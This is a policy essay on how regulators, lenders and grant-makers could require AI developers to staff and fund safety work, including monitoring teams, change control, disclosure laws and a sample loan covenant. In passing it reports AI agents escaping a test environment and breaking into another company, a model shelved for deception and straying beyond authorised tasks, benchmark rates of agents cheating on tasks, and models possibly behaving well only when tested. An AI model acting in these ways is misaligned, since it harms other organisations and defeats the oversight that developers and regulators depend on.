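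| Research alignment | 40 | Compute that the company sets aside each quarter | The board reviews the research plan |
| Check the safety system for the board | 3 | Access to all safety records | An outside auditor steps in |

The company needs the ten monitoring posts to keep two people on duty at all hours. That takes 336 hours of work a week, and each person provides about 34 if they work a 40-hour week but are away a seventh of the time for holidays, illness and training. A supervisor can check that calculation, or ask why two people are still enough when the number of agents has doubled.

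Nobody can derive the figure of 40 alignment researchers this way. A nuclear operator knows roughly what it takes to keep a reactor cool, but no one knows how much research it would take to make a highly capable AI system safe. For that part of the baseline, the supervisor would have to judge whether a research plan is serious, which is much harder than checking a shift pattern. The nuclear model therefore fits monitoring, security and testing better than it fits open-ended research.

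Change control may be easier to apply to AI developers, because it only requires comparing a company's staff and resources with what it had before. A developer could handle a single vacancy internally, but would have to write a justification and get an independent internal review before cutting a safety team's staff or compute by more than 10%. It would have to notify the supervisor before disbanding a team or removing someone's power to stop a release. Compute would need the same protection as staff. The nuclear condition doesn't provide this, because running a reactor doesn't use up chips that safety teams need.

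Under such rules, before disbanding the Superalignment team in 2024, OpenAI would have had to explain who would take over the team's research. OpenAI's repeated refusals to give the team extra chips would also have counted together as a series of small cuts. Anthropic could still have moved more than 100 staff into safety work in November 2026, though it would have had to check that their old jobs didn't include safety tasks. It would have to justify moving them back if their new posts had become part of the baseline.

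Under that last rule, a company may hesitate to enlarge a safety team because it would need permission to shrink it later. The baseline should therefore include only the posts that the company's current risks require, leaving the company free to add and remove others.

A baseline like this is a form of entity-based regulation, which places duties on a company as a whole instead of on each model it sells. ONR applies its condition this way, to headquarters as well as the reactor site. The approach suits safety resources because the same safety staff work on several models, often long before any goes on sale.

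The AI Act attaches its duties mainly to models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear how the Act could be enforced in this case, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. The Code asks signatories to manage risks during development too, but it can't extend the Act. A duty on the company would cover the staff who were supposed to contain those agents, whether or not the model had been released.

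### The authority to object

Meeting a staffing baseline achieves little if managers can ignore safety staff or dismiss them for doing their jobs. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation deals with part of this problem. It requires many organisations that handle personal data to appoint a data protection officer, who checks that they follow the law. Under Article 38, the employer must give the officer the resources the job needs and must not instruct the officer on how to do it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management, and the employer can't dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job.

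The EU's AI Code gives its monitoring executive less protection than Article 38 gives data protection officers. The executive has to be separate from research and products, but the measure that creates the role includes no protection against dismissal and no power to stop a release. Article 38 makes it safer for data protection officers to object, but it doesn't give them a veto either, so managers can still go ahead.

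OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to its safety chief, Saachi Jain (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. Giving up a planned release shows that OpenAI took its tests seriously. But there is no public sign that the chief executive wanted to release the model anyway, so the episode doesn't settle whether OpenAI's safety staff could have stopped the release on their own.

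Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside group that examined the incident. He wrote that OpenAI cited how he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

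OpenAI denies this. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It also said that there had been a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Balesni says he never shared the company's intellectual property. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

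A rule like Article 38 wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from dismissing someone who leaked secrets, since it protects people only when they are doing their job. But it would have given the researchers a claim to bring before a court, where OpenAI would probably have had to explain what they had done. The Code would help them less, because it mentions not retaliating against staff who report systemic risks to "competent authorities" only as an example of a healthy risk culture, and METR is a non-profit, not an authority.

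A supervisor could act without deciding who is right. Under the nuclear system, replacing an individual falls mainly under a separate licence condition on qualified staff, but change control also covers any wider effect on safety. An inspector at OpenAI could have asked who would take over Korbak's work with METR, and whether that person had the same access and experience. The inspector could also have asked the remaining researchers whether they still felt able to raise concerns. Wang thinks many don't, and wrote that the message to staff was that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next".

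### Who decides what is adequate

The main objection to an adequacy duty is that the company will decide what "adequate" means unless the supervisor has the expertise to disagree. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) makes a version of this argument about Europe. The AI Office judges compliance by criteria that the companies partly set themselves, and the companies don't have to identify important decisions, such as when to stop testing, as choices they made.

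The Code's definitions add to the problem. It defines "appropriate" partly by reference to best practice, which it defines as the methods that providers of these models accept as best. If every developer understaffed its safety teams, understaffing would be the accepted practice. The definition of "appropriate" also allows for the "state of the art", which goes beyond best practice, but a supervisor needs expertise to say what that is.

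The AI Office is short of staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for the most advanced models had 36 staff when its new powers began. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that it would cover 5 to 15 companies, which would give the unit between two and seven people per company, while Anthropic alone employs thousands. The same experts had called for a unit of 100, and the AI researcher Théophile Touzet thinks the job will probably take more than 150, according to the Swedish report *EU blir världens AI-polis* (Dagens PS). The report attributes the slow hiring largely to rigid EU pay scales.

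The unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Its current head, Matthieu Delescluse, has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on Politico.

The Commission is adding 38 people to the AI Office, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), though the safety unit still had only about 40 people in late September. A panel of 60 independent scientists also supports the office, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Governments can hire better than this, as the Code's drafters point out: the UK's AI Security Institute recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by approaching them directly, paying well above normal government salaries and hiring quickly.

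Nuclear inspection also partly answers the objection, because much of it doesn't depend on knowing the right number of staff. In routine inspections, ONR's inspectors look for symptoms of a shortage, such as unfunded safety improvements, late maintenance, posts that stay empty, and unqualified people who fill in for months. They don't normally examine finances. They also check whether the people in post can realistically do the work, since a name on an organisation chart is little evidence of that. They put similar questions to the board, managers and ordinary workers, which makes it harder for a company to rely on a polished account from senior leaders.

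This would have worked well on OpenAI's Superalignment team. An inspector could have asked the researchers which requests for chips their managers had refused, and then asked the managers why, without needing a theory of how much compute alignment research requires. A supervisor with only a few large developers to watch can also compare them. If one keeps ten people on monitoring and another with just as many agents keeps two, the second should have to explain the difference.

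These methods are good at finding gaps between what a company planned and what it provides, but much less effective when the plan itself is inadequate. Someone has to understand the hazards well enough to reject such a plan. ONR's guide is a set of instructions for inspectors, so it isn't evidence of how often they catch a shortage or prevent an accident.

Inspectors need access too. AP reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. But Mondaq describes interviews and inspections of premises only for AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot built by the model's own developer. For the models themselves, it describes demands for information, followed if necessary by the AI Office's own tests. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter from November in which several campaign groups and researchers complained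 that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves. They urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute. Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the companies, according to Martino Lena.

Even a skilled supervisor with good access would need time. ONR spent three years in discussion with NNB GenCo, the company behind the Hinkley Point C power station, before concluding that the company had the essential elements of an adequate organisation. AI developers release several generations of models in that time. A developer's first baseline would therefore have to take effect provisionally, and the supervisor would have to correct it while the developer was training its next model.

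## The case for regulating disclosure and results instead of resources

Requiring a fixed share of resources for safety and requiring adequate resources both mean that somebody outside the company must decide how much safety work is enough. Two other approaches leave that decision to the company. Disclosure rules make it publish what it does and let outsiders check. Rules on results set a standard for its models, or make it pay for the harm its models cause, regardless of how much it spends on safety.

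Supporters of both approaches argue that resources are a poor proxy for safety. OpenAI's monitoring system uses about 20,000 chip-hours for every 100,000 it monitors. If an engineer found a way to catch the same misbehaviour with 10,000, the models would be just as safe. But if a law counted monitoring towards a minimum share of compute for safety, the improvement would look like a cut in safety work. OpenAI could use the freed chip-hours for other safety research, but it would have less reason to look for more efficient methods.

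A rule on results lets a developer keep the savings when it finds a cheaper way to prevent harm. In the earlier example, a developer would drop the $100 million project because most of the harm it would prevent falls on others. If the law makes the developer pay for all of that harm, the project becomes worth funding. If someone then finds a way to prevent the same harm for $20 million, the developer can switch to it without asking anyone.

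The case for disclosure is that lawmakers know little about which safety practices work. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, warns that rules made too early may entrench practices that don't work, while waiting may leave society exposed. It proposes that companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices and publish the evidence for them, while the government checks their claims. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the companies. If the disclosures covered resources, several years of published figures would also give lawmakers a better basis for setting a minimum share than anything they have now.

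### What California makes companies disclose

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the leading example of this approach. It applies to developers that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and places extra duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main duties. All covered developers must publish a transparency report on their models, report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days (24 hours if lives are at risk), give staff an internal channel for raising concerns, and tell them their whistleblower rights. The larger developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state a quarterly summary of the risks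 from using their models internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

None of these duties requires a company to devote a set number of staff, budget or amount of compute to safety, or to disclose how much it devotes. The closest is a requirement that the framework describe governance structures, which the California Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) mentions in its summary of the state's rules. A company could meet this requirement by describing a safety committee without disclosing how many people work for it. Companies have to implement the frameworks they publish, so including a staffing level would commit a company to meeting it, which gives the company's lawyers a good reason to leave the number out.

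The law is weaker on verification than on disclosure. An earlier version required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to satisfy opponents, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. SB 813 doesn't restore it. The bill lets the state approve independent verification organisations, but developers don't have to hire them, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out.

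### What the November 2026 report would add

The proposals in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the state report that Newsom released in November, would give officials much more to check and more power to act on what they find. California's Government Operations Agency produced the report in consultation with the four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. The state would set baseline safety standards itself, and independent evaluators would test companies' work at every stage of training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

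Companies would have to prove that they comply. If they couldn't, Wiblin explains, a court could bar them from developing any more models until they did. They would also have to report every loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt, and the deadline for most incident reports would fall from 15 days to two.

Under the plan Wiblin describes, companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic disclosure of the compute that developers give to experiments directed by AI. Anthropic's figures for one week in July are a start, but a regulator needs figures collected over time. Quarterly reports could show, for example, that a company's safety share had dropped from 6% to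 4% while its automated research had doubled, but only if they listed safety separately. Wiblin's account doesn't mention such a requirement.

Officials could impose the proposed cap on compute for automated AI research if they judged the risk unacceptable. The cap limits that one activity but sets no minimum for safety, so a company could move all the freed compute to experiments by human researchers that make its models more capable.

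The cap could reduce safety work if it covered automated safety research. In Anthropic's sample week, safety's share of the research done by AI systems was about twice its share of all research, so a cap that made no exception for safety would cut safety work disproportionately. The legislature could exempt safety research, but it would need a definition that companies couldn't evade by relabelling other work.

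The cap is far from certain to become law. When Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, welcomed the report, he named standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but not the cap. Unless the legislature uses a faster procedure, a law it passes in 2027 won't take effect until January 2028.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also propose starting with disclosure about automated research. The government would wait until that research crossed a danger threshold before encouraging companies to move resources from the riskiest projects to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. They aren't sure that even this would do more good than harm. Under their plan, the government would try to influence how companies divide their resources only in an emergency, whereas a minimum share would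 apply all the time.

### What each federal proposal would make a company prove

Several proposals for a national law focus on results, but they differ widely in what a company would have to prove and to whom.

| Proposal | What the company would have to prove | Who would judge |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | That its safeguards are good enough for a model's benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk | A licensed private verifier, at least every six months |
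| Anthropic's draft bill | That it has tested its models, published the findings and had them evaluated | Registered evaluators; a federal judge decides whether to halt a model |
| OpenAI's proposal | That it monitors its models for misalignment and has effective safeguards | Independent assessors, under rules still to be written |
| Senate duty of care | That it is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, if asked | The commerce secretary |
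| Hawley's liability approach | Nothing in advance; after an injury, the victim would have to show that a faulty product caused it | A court |

None of these is law, and Trump suggested in September that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI.

The most detailed of them is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026. LegiScan lists it as pending in committee. Its strictest duties apply to developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The bill measures spending only to decide which companies to cover. Because it counts security and evaluation along with training toward the $10 billion, the total wouldn't show how much a company spends on safety.

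The test of benefits against risk can be lenient, and it allows more danger the more useful a model is. Suppose a model would bring $300 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $10 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model passes. If the company could halve the danger for $1 billion, it would prevent $50 billion of expected harm, but the test doesn't require it to do so.

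The consequences of a bad assessment are also limited. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for violations such as not hiring a verifier, denying it access or failing to report how the developer will respond to its findings, but lists none for a bad assessment. A company whose verifier found its safeguards inadequate would have to publish a summary of the findings, and a new Under Secretary of Commerce could write rules on when it must fix the problems. The commerce secretary could suspend the model only if the danger was imminent, and the government would have to justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

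The bill puts more pressure on verifiers, which lose their licence if models they approved fall short, unless they had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. In the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Andrew Freedman, who heads the organisation Fathom, supports the bill because verifiers would be "accountable for real-world outcomes". But the bill also protects verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, so one whose approval ended in disaster might lose its business but face no other penalty.

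The FRONTIER Act does address resources to some extent. A separate yearly audit must examine whether a developer has appointed senior people to carry out its safety framework and given them enough authority. A verifier could also recommend that a company hire more monitoring staff. But while applicants for a verifier's licence must document their staff's technical qualifications, the bill sets no similar requirement for developers' own safety teams.

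Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make it harder for the government to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. No other agency could step in. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

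Hashim (2026) goes further in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, arguing that the draft might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Recent events give this some support. In June the government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, apparently without having to show a court that disaster was imminent. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that, after the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

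OpenAI's proposal puts more of the burden on the company. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, writes that developers should have to monitor for misaligned behaviour and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) objects that well-resourced developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. Lehane partly answers this by limiting the rules to the handful of richest laboratories. But if those laboratories already comply, the rules would mainly stop them from doing less later, which has some value because many companies have weakened their voluntary pledges.

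The Senate's duty of care comes closest to regulating resources. Business Standard's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary could demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test products, but that it was unclear what "reasonable" would mean. If the secretary decided that having two people watch thousands of AI agents was unreasonable, the duty would work much like a requirement for adequate resources. The secretary could also decide that a document describing the company's good intentions was enough.

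*Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes a hearing at which Senator Josh Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers. This approach leaves safety decisions to companies and makes them pay for the harm their products cause. It gives a company the strongest reason to find the cheapest way to be safe, but only for harms it can afford to pay for. Take the 1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster again, and suppose the company is worth $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would therefore turn down a $20 billion project that eliminated the risk.

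### When a required level changes nothing

A minimum standard may also have no effect because companies already meet it, or because one company does more and others respond by doing less. Tsoy (2026) uses a mathematical model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* to work out when each happens.

One AI provider sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot for customer service. The chatbot sometimes makes costly mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. Both the provider and the agencies can make these mistakes rarer by collecting more data for safety training. The provider decides how much to collect and then bargains with each agency over the price of access. Each agency decides how much of its own data to add, and then the agencies compete for customers.

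If the provider collects *n* units of data and an agency adds *k*, the agency's chatbot has an effective total of

*k* + *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup>

Here *ρ* is between 0 and 1, because general data helps a travel agency less than its own data does. The agency adds data until one more unit would cost more than it saves. Tsoy calls the total at that point *k*<sub>m</sub>, so the agency adds *k*<sub>m</sub> − *n*<sup>*ρ*</sup>, or nothing if the provider's data is already enough.

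The next table uses invented numbers, with *k*<sub>m</sub> = 10 and *ρ* = ½, so the provider's contribution is the square root of what it collects. Without any rule, the provider would collect 36 units.

| Minimum for the provider | Provider collects | Provider's contribution | Agency adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 25 | 36 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| 64 | 64 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
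| 144 | 144 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

A minimum of 25 changes nothing, because the provider already does more. A minimum of 64 makes the provider do more, but each agency does less and the chatbots are no safer. That rule may still save money, because every agency benefits from the provider's data instead of collecting its own. Only the minimum of 144 makes the chatbots safer.

A regulator could instead set a minimum for each agency's total. A minimum of 10 or less would change nothing, and a minimum of 12 would raise the total to 12. If the minimum is too high, though, the agencies may stop using the chatbot, or the provider may leave the market.

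In this model, extra effort by one party never lowers the total, but that result depends on the assumptions. Tsoy notes that in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, which had a different cost formula and only one firm buying access, weak safety rules could backfire.

Tsoy also finds that competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would be best for the industry's profits. This is the opposite of a race in which two developers both cut safety. The agencies lose reputation or face penalties when their own chatbots make mistakes, so safety helps them compete. The provider, however, may invest too little in safety because it doesn't receive the full benefit.

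These results apply to everyday errors, not catastrophic risks, and Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce every rule perfectly. The model also can't show whether it is better to regulate resources or results. In the model, more safety data always means fewer mistakes, so requiring a minimum amount of data is the same as setting a maximum rate of mistakes. But the case for regulating results is that, in practice, safety spending doesn't reliably produce safety.

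### Whether anyone can measure the results

Some results can already be measured. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan published its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

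The two Google models are good evidence against judging safety by a company's resources, because one cheated almost eight times as often as the other. Some of the gap may come from progress between generations of models, but a single safety share for Google would not show the gap at all. A regulator deciding which model to worry about would learn far more from Gray Swan's results.

A legal limit on cheating would be harder to rely on. If the law capped the rate at 5%, developers would have a strong reason to train their models on scenarios like Gray Swan's, and the models might behave well only when they recognised a test. Cheating on a task is also much less serious than the disasters these laws are meant to prevent. A model that rarely cheats could still do something catastrophic in a situation nobody thought to test.

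Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR examined this claim in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. If METR is correct, the low risk so far is little evidence that Anthropic's safety work will be good enough for its next models.

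METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version would therefore have judged the monitoring too favourably, which is a problem for disclosure rules. This also supports giving outside reviewers access to unredacted material, as both the FRONTIER Act and the California report propose.

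The strongest objection to regulating by results is that catastrophes are too rare to provide useful data. Suppose five developers each go three years without one, which gives 15 company-years. Even if each developer had an 18% chance of a catastrophe every year, there would be about a 5% chance that none occurred in that time. Showing with 95% confidence that each developer's yearly risk was below 1% would take about 300 company-years without a catastrophe, or 60 years for the five developers, and by then the models would be very different from those at the start.

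Near misses are more common than disasters. METR's investigation in August found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents were involved in the July attack on Hugging Face. The attack gave regulators far more to learn from than a month without incidents would have. The California report's plan to make companies disclose every loss of control would produce more of this evidence. But a company that monitors its agents closely will find more near misses than one that barely monitors them, so punishing companies for high counts would reward weak monitoring.

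## The case for conditions set by lenders, grant-makers and investors

Minimum shares, adequacy duties and disclosure rules need a government to impose them, but a funder and a developer can agree on conditions by contract. A bank about to lend an AI developer $2 billion, for example, can make safety staffing one of the terms, and the developer has to comply from the day it signs.

A contract can also be more specific than a law. A statute has to suit every frontier developer, including future ones, whereas a loan agreement can list the posts that one company needs to monitor its own AI agents. If the list is wrong, the two sides can amend it by letter. A funder that pays in stages can also penalize a breach without first winning a court case, by withholding the next payment until the company has filled the posts.

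### How funders attach conditions to money

Suppose the bank agrees to pay the $2 billion in four instalments of $500 million, six months apart. It could refuse to pay the first until the developer has appointed a head of monitoring. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, calls conditions of this kind prior actions. *The impact of IMF conditionality on government health expenditure* (Stubbs, Kentikelenis and colleagues, 2017) describes them as the strictest conditions the IMF sets. The IMF uses them especially when its staff doubt that a government is committed to the programme.

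A condition that must be met before payment stops applying once the money is paid, so a developer could appoint someone to a safety post, collect the money and abolish the post days later. Under a covenant, the company promises to keep the post filled until it has repaid the loan. Paying in stages makes the covenant easier to enforce, because the bank can check that the post is still filled before each instalment. After the last one, the bank can only charge more for the loan or demand its money back.

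A lender can also tie the interest rate to a target. In a sustainability-linked loan, the borrower pays a slightly lower rate if it meets a goal such as cutting its carbon emissions, and a slightly higher one if it doesn't. A bank could do the same with safety staff, but the penalty would have to be larger than what the company saves by cutting them. If the rate on the $2 billion rises by a quarter of a percentage point when the company drops its monitoring team, the company pays $5 million more a year. If the team has ten people who each cost $1 million a year, the company saves $10 million by dismissing them all and is still $5 million better off. Keeping the team would be cheaper only if the rate rose by more than half a point.

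### Staffing conditions that funders already impose

The World Bank routinely makes borrowers hire particular specialists. Under its environmental and social policy, the bank and the borrower agree on the conditions for the bank's support and write them into a commitment plan, and the bank monitors the project against it (World Bank, 2020). A small project may need only a few specialists. NAWEC's *Gambia Water and Sanitation Project ESCP* (2026) requires one environmental specialist and one social specialist in the unit that runs the project.

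The Government of South Sudan's *South Sudan Connectivity for Growth Project Environmental and Social Commitment Plan* (2025) commits the government to filling six posts within 30 days of the transport project's official start and keeping them filled until the project ends. The posts include a health and safety specialist and a specialist in gender-based violence. The government must also make its contractors appoint safety and environmental officers within 30 days of winning a contract. The plan is part of the financing agreement, so leaving a post empty breaks the agreement.

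The government must report to the lender every quarter, and within 48 hours of learning about a serious accident. It then has ten days to explain the causes and propose a remedy. The plan lists six things the quarterly reports must contain, such as complaints and the state of various documents, but they don't include whether the specialists are still in their posts. Although the lender could easily ask, a careful drafter would require the borrower to report this.

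The plan also treats some obligations as more urgent than others. The government can't withdraw money for the emergency-response part of the project until it has written a manual that the lender accepts. The plan sets no such condition for the six specialists. It lists the unit's staffing as an indicator of whether the project is ready to begin, which gives the lender a reason to complain but doesn't automatically stop the money.

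Companies that borrow from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's sister organisation for private business, face something closer to an adequacy duty. IFC's *Performance Standards on Environmental and Social Sustainability* (2012) require a client to name the people responsible for environmental and social risks, give them clear authority, and provide "sufficient" human and financial resources on an ongoing basis. Those people must have the knowledge and experience to do the work. If a project could do significant damage, the client must also hire outside experts to verify its monitoring. The standards don't set a number of staff, which makes sense because they cover projects as different as hotels and copper mines.

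Grant-makers can likewise require either a specific post or enough staff. The Common Rule, the US standard for federally supported research on human subjects, requires enough staff. The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB functions and operations* (2020) requires each ethics board to have meeting space and "sufficient staff" for its reviews and records. AAHRPP, an organisation that accredits research-ethics programmes, has no formula for sufficiency. It judges a programme's resources sufficient if the programme meets all the other standards. If the programme fails one, AAHRPP considers whether a lack of resources is the reason.

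This works reasonably well for an ethics office, where a shortage of staff soon leads to late reviews and missing records. It would work much less well for an AI developer's safety team that is supposed to prevent a rare disaster, because the team could file every report on time and still be far too small to prevent one.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund biomedical research, require some institutions to appoint a biological safety officer. The NIH (2024) guidelines for genetic research apply this requirement to any institution that works at either of the two highest containment levels, grows modified organisms in volumes above ten litres, or studies gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population. The officer inspects laboratories, investigates accidents and sits on the committee that approves experiments. At least two committee members must come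 from outside the institution, which must send NIH a list of the committee's members each year.

Under the NIH guidelines, whether an institution needs a safety officer depends on how dangerous its research is, not on the institution's size. A funder could write a similar rule for AI, requiring a company to have a safety officer once it trains a model above a certain capability or lets agents run unattended on its own computers. Such a rule is easier to justify than a ratio of safety staff to other staff, but it guarantees very little time spent on safety. The NIH guidelines list the officer's duties but set no minimum hours for them.

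NIH may soon replace the guidelines. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) contains a draft policy that would cover dangerous natural organisms as well as modified ones. It would still require a safety officer for high-containment and gene-drive work but would drop the ten-litre rule. NIH would have to approve an institution's written assurance, naming the responsible staff, before the institution could start any research the policy covers. The policy would also apply to research that NIH doesn't pay for if the institution receives some NIH money. An institution that broke the rules could face extra conditions, lose its grant or find it harder to win the next one.

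The draft is also meant to avoid punishing people for reporting near misses. An institution could describe them in confidence to a new analysis centre, and NIH couldn't use the reports to cut the institution's funding unless the incident had infected somebody or released an organism. An AI funder would need to make a similar promise to avoid discouraging careful monitoring.

### A sample covenant for an AI developer

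A bank could adapt these examples to write a staffing covenant for the $2 billion loan. All the terms in this table are invented.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Promise | From 30 days after the first instalment until it repays the loan, the company employs at least ten qualified people whose main job is to monitor its AI agents. Two are on duty at all hours, and either can shut down an agent without asking a manager. |
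| Test | The company is in breach if it has fewer than ten such staff, or if fewer than two are on duty for more than 20 hours in a quarter. |
| Evidence | The company sends payroll records and shift logs within ten days of the end of each quarter, and reports any vacancy within 48 hours. An auditor chosen by the bank can interview the staff in private. |
| Cure period | The company has 45 days to fill a vacancy. Until then it runs fewer agents, in proportion to the missing staff. |
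| Consequence | After 45 days, the bank withholds the next instalment and raises the interest rate by one percentage point. After another 90 days, it can demand repayment. |

Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes ten staff, by the same calculation as in the hypothetical staffing baseline earlier. The shift logs matter more than the payroll because, if the bank counted staff only on the last day of each quarter, the company could move people over from other teams for an afternoon.

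The cure period allows for ordinary resignations, which aren't evidence of how seriously a company takes safety. But the agents are no less dangerous while a post is vacant, so if one of the ten monitors leaves, the company has to run a tenth fewer agents until it hires a replacement. This also gives the managers who want those agents a good reason to help with recruitment.

The penalties rise in steps because the bank needs threats it would carry out. No bank would recall a $2 billion loan over one vacancy, since that could bankrupt the borrower and cost the bank far more than anyone else. Raising the rate by one percentage point is much more believable. That would add $20 million a year in interest, twice the cost of the monitoring team, so the company couldn't save money by dismissing the team and paying the higher rate.

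The covenant leaves out alignment research, because the bank would have no shift pattern from which to work out the number of researchers.

### How often borrowers meet the conditions

IMF programmes often include minimum spending levels for health, education and other social priorities, which are a fairly close match for a safety spending floor. Stubbs and colleagues studied 484 documents on IMF programmes in 16 West African countries between 1995 and 2014 and found 283 of these floors. Governments met 97 of the 210 floors whose outcomes could be determined, or 46%. The rate for all 283 would be between 34% and 60%, depending on how many of the other 73 they met.

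Results varied a lot between countries. Ghana met 12 of the 16 floors with known results and Guinea met 3 of 17. The researchers cite the Gambia in 2012 as a case where a floor contributed to a larger health budget.

Many social spending floors failed because they competed with conditions that the IMF cared about more. The same programmes limited government deficits, and a government short of money could stay within those limits by spending less on clinics. Benin cut its spending on poverty reduction, including health, in 2005 to "ensure achievement of the main fiscal objectives". Guinea and Sierra Leone reported that they couldn't meet their floors because their IMF programmes also required them to cut expenditure.

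Some IMF conditions directly discouraged hiring. In 95 of the 211 country-years when IMF conditions applied, they included layoffs, limits on recruitment or caps on the public wage bill. Ghana had a wage ceiling until late 2006, even though its finance minister had told the IMF that the civil service was losing productive staff, especially in health. Between 2004 and 2007, nurses and midwives in Ghana fell from 0.92 to 0.68 per 1,000 people, and doctors from 0.15 to 0.07. The ceiling may not have caused all of this decline, since doctors also leave poor countries for other reasons.

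Stubbs and colleagues looked for an effect across all 16 countries using a statistical model of health spending from 1995 to 2012. The model compares each country with itself over time and adjusts for income, foreign aid, war and the fact that governments choose whether to go to the IMF. Each additional binding condition (one that can hold up the loan) was associated with 0.248% less government health spending per person (95% confidence interval 0.060% to 0.435%). The researchers report a yearly average of 25 binding conditions during a programme, which corresponds to about 6% less spending.

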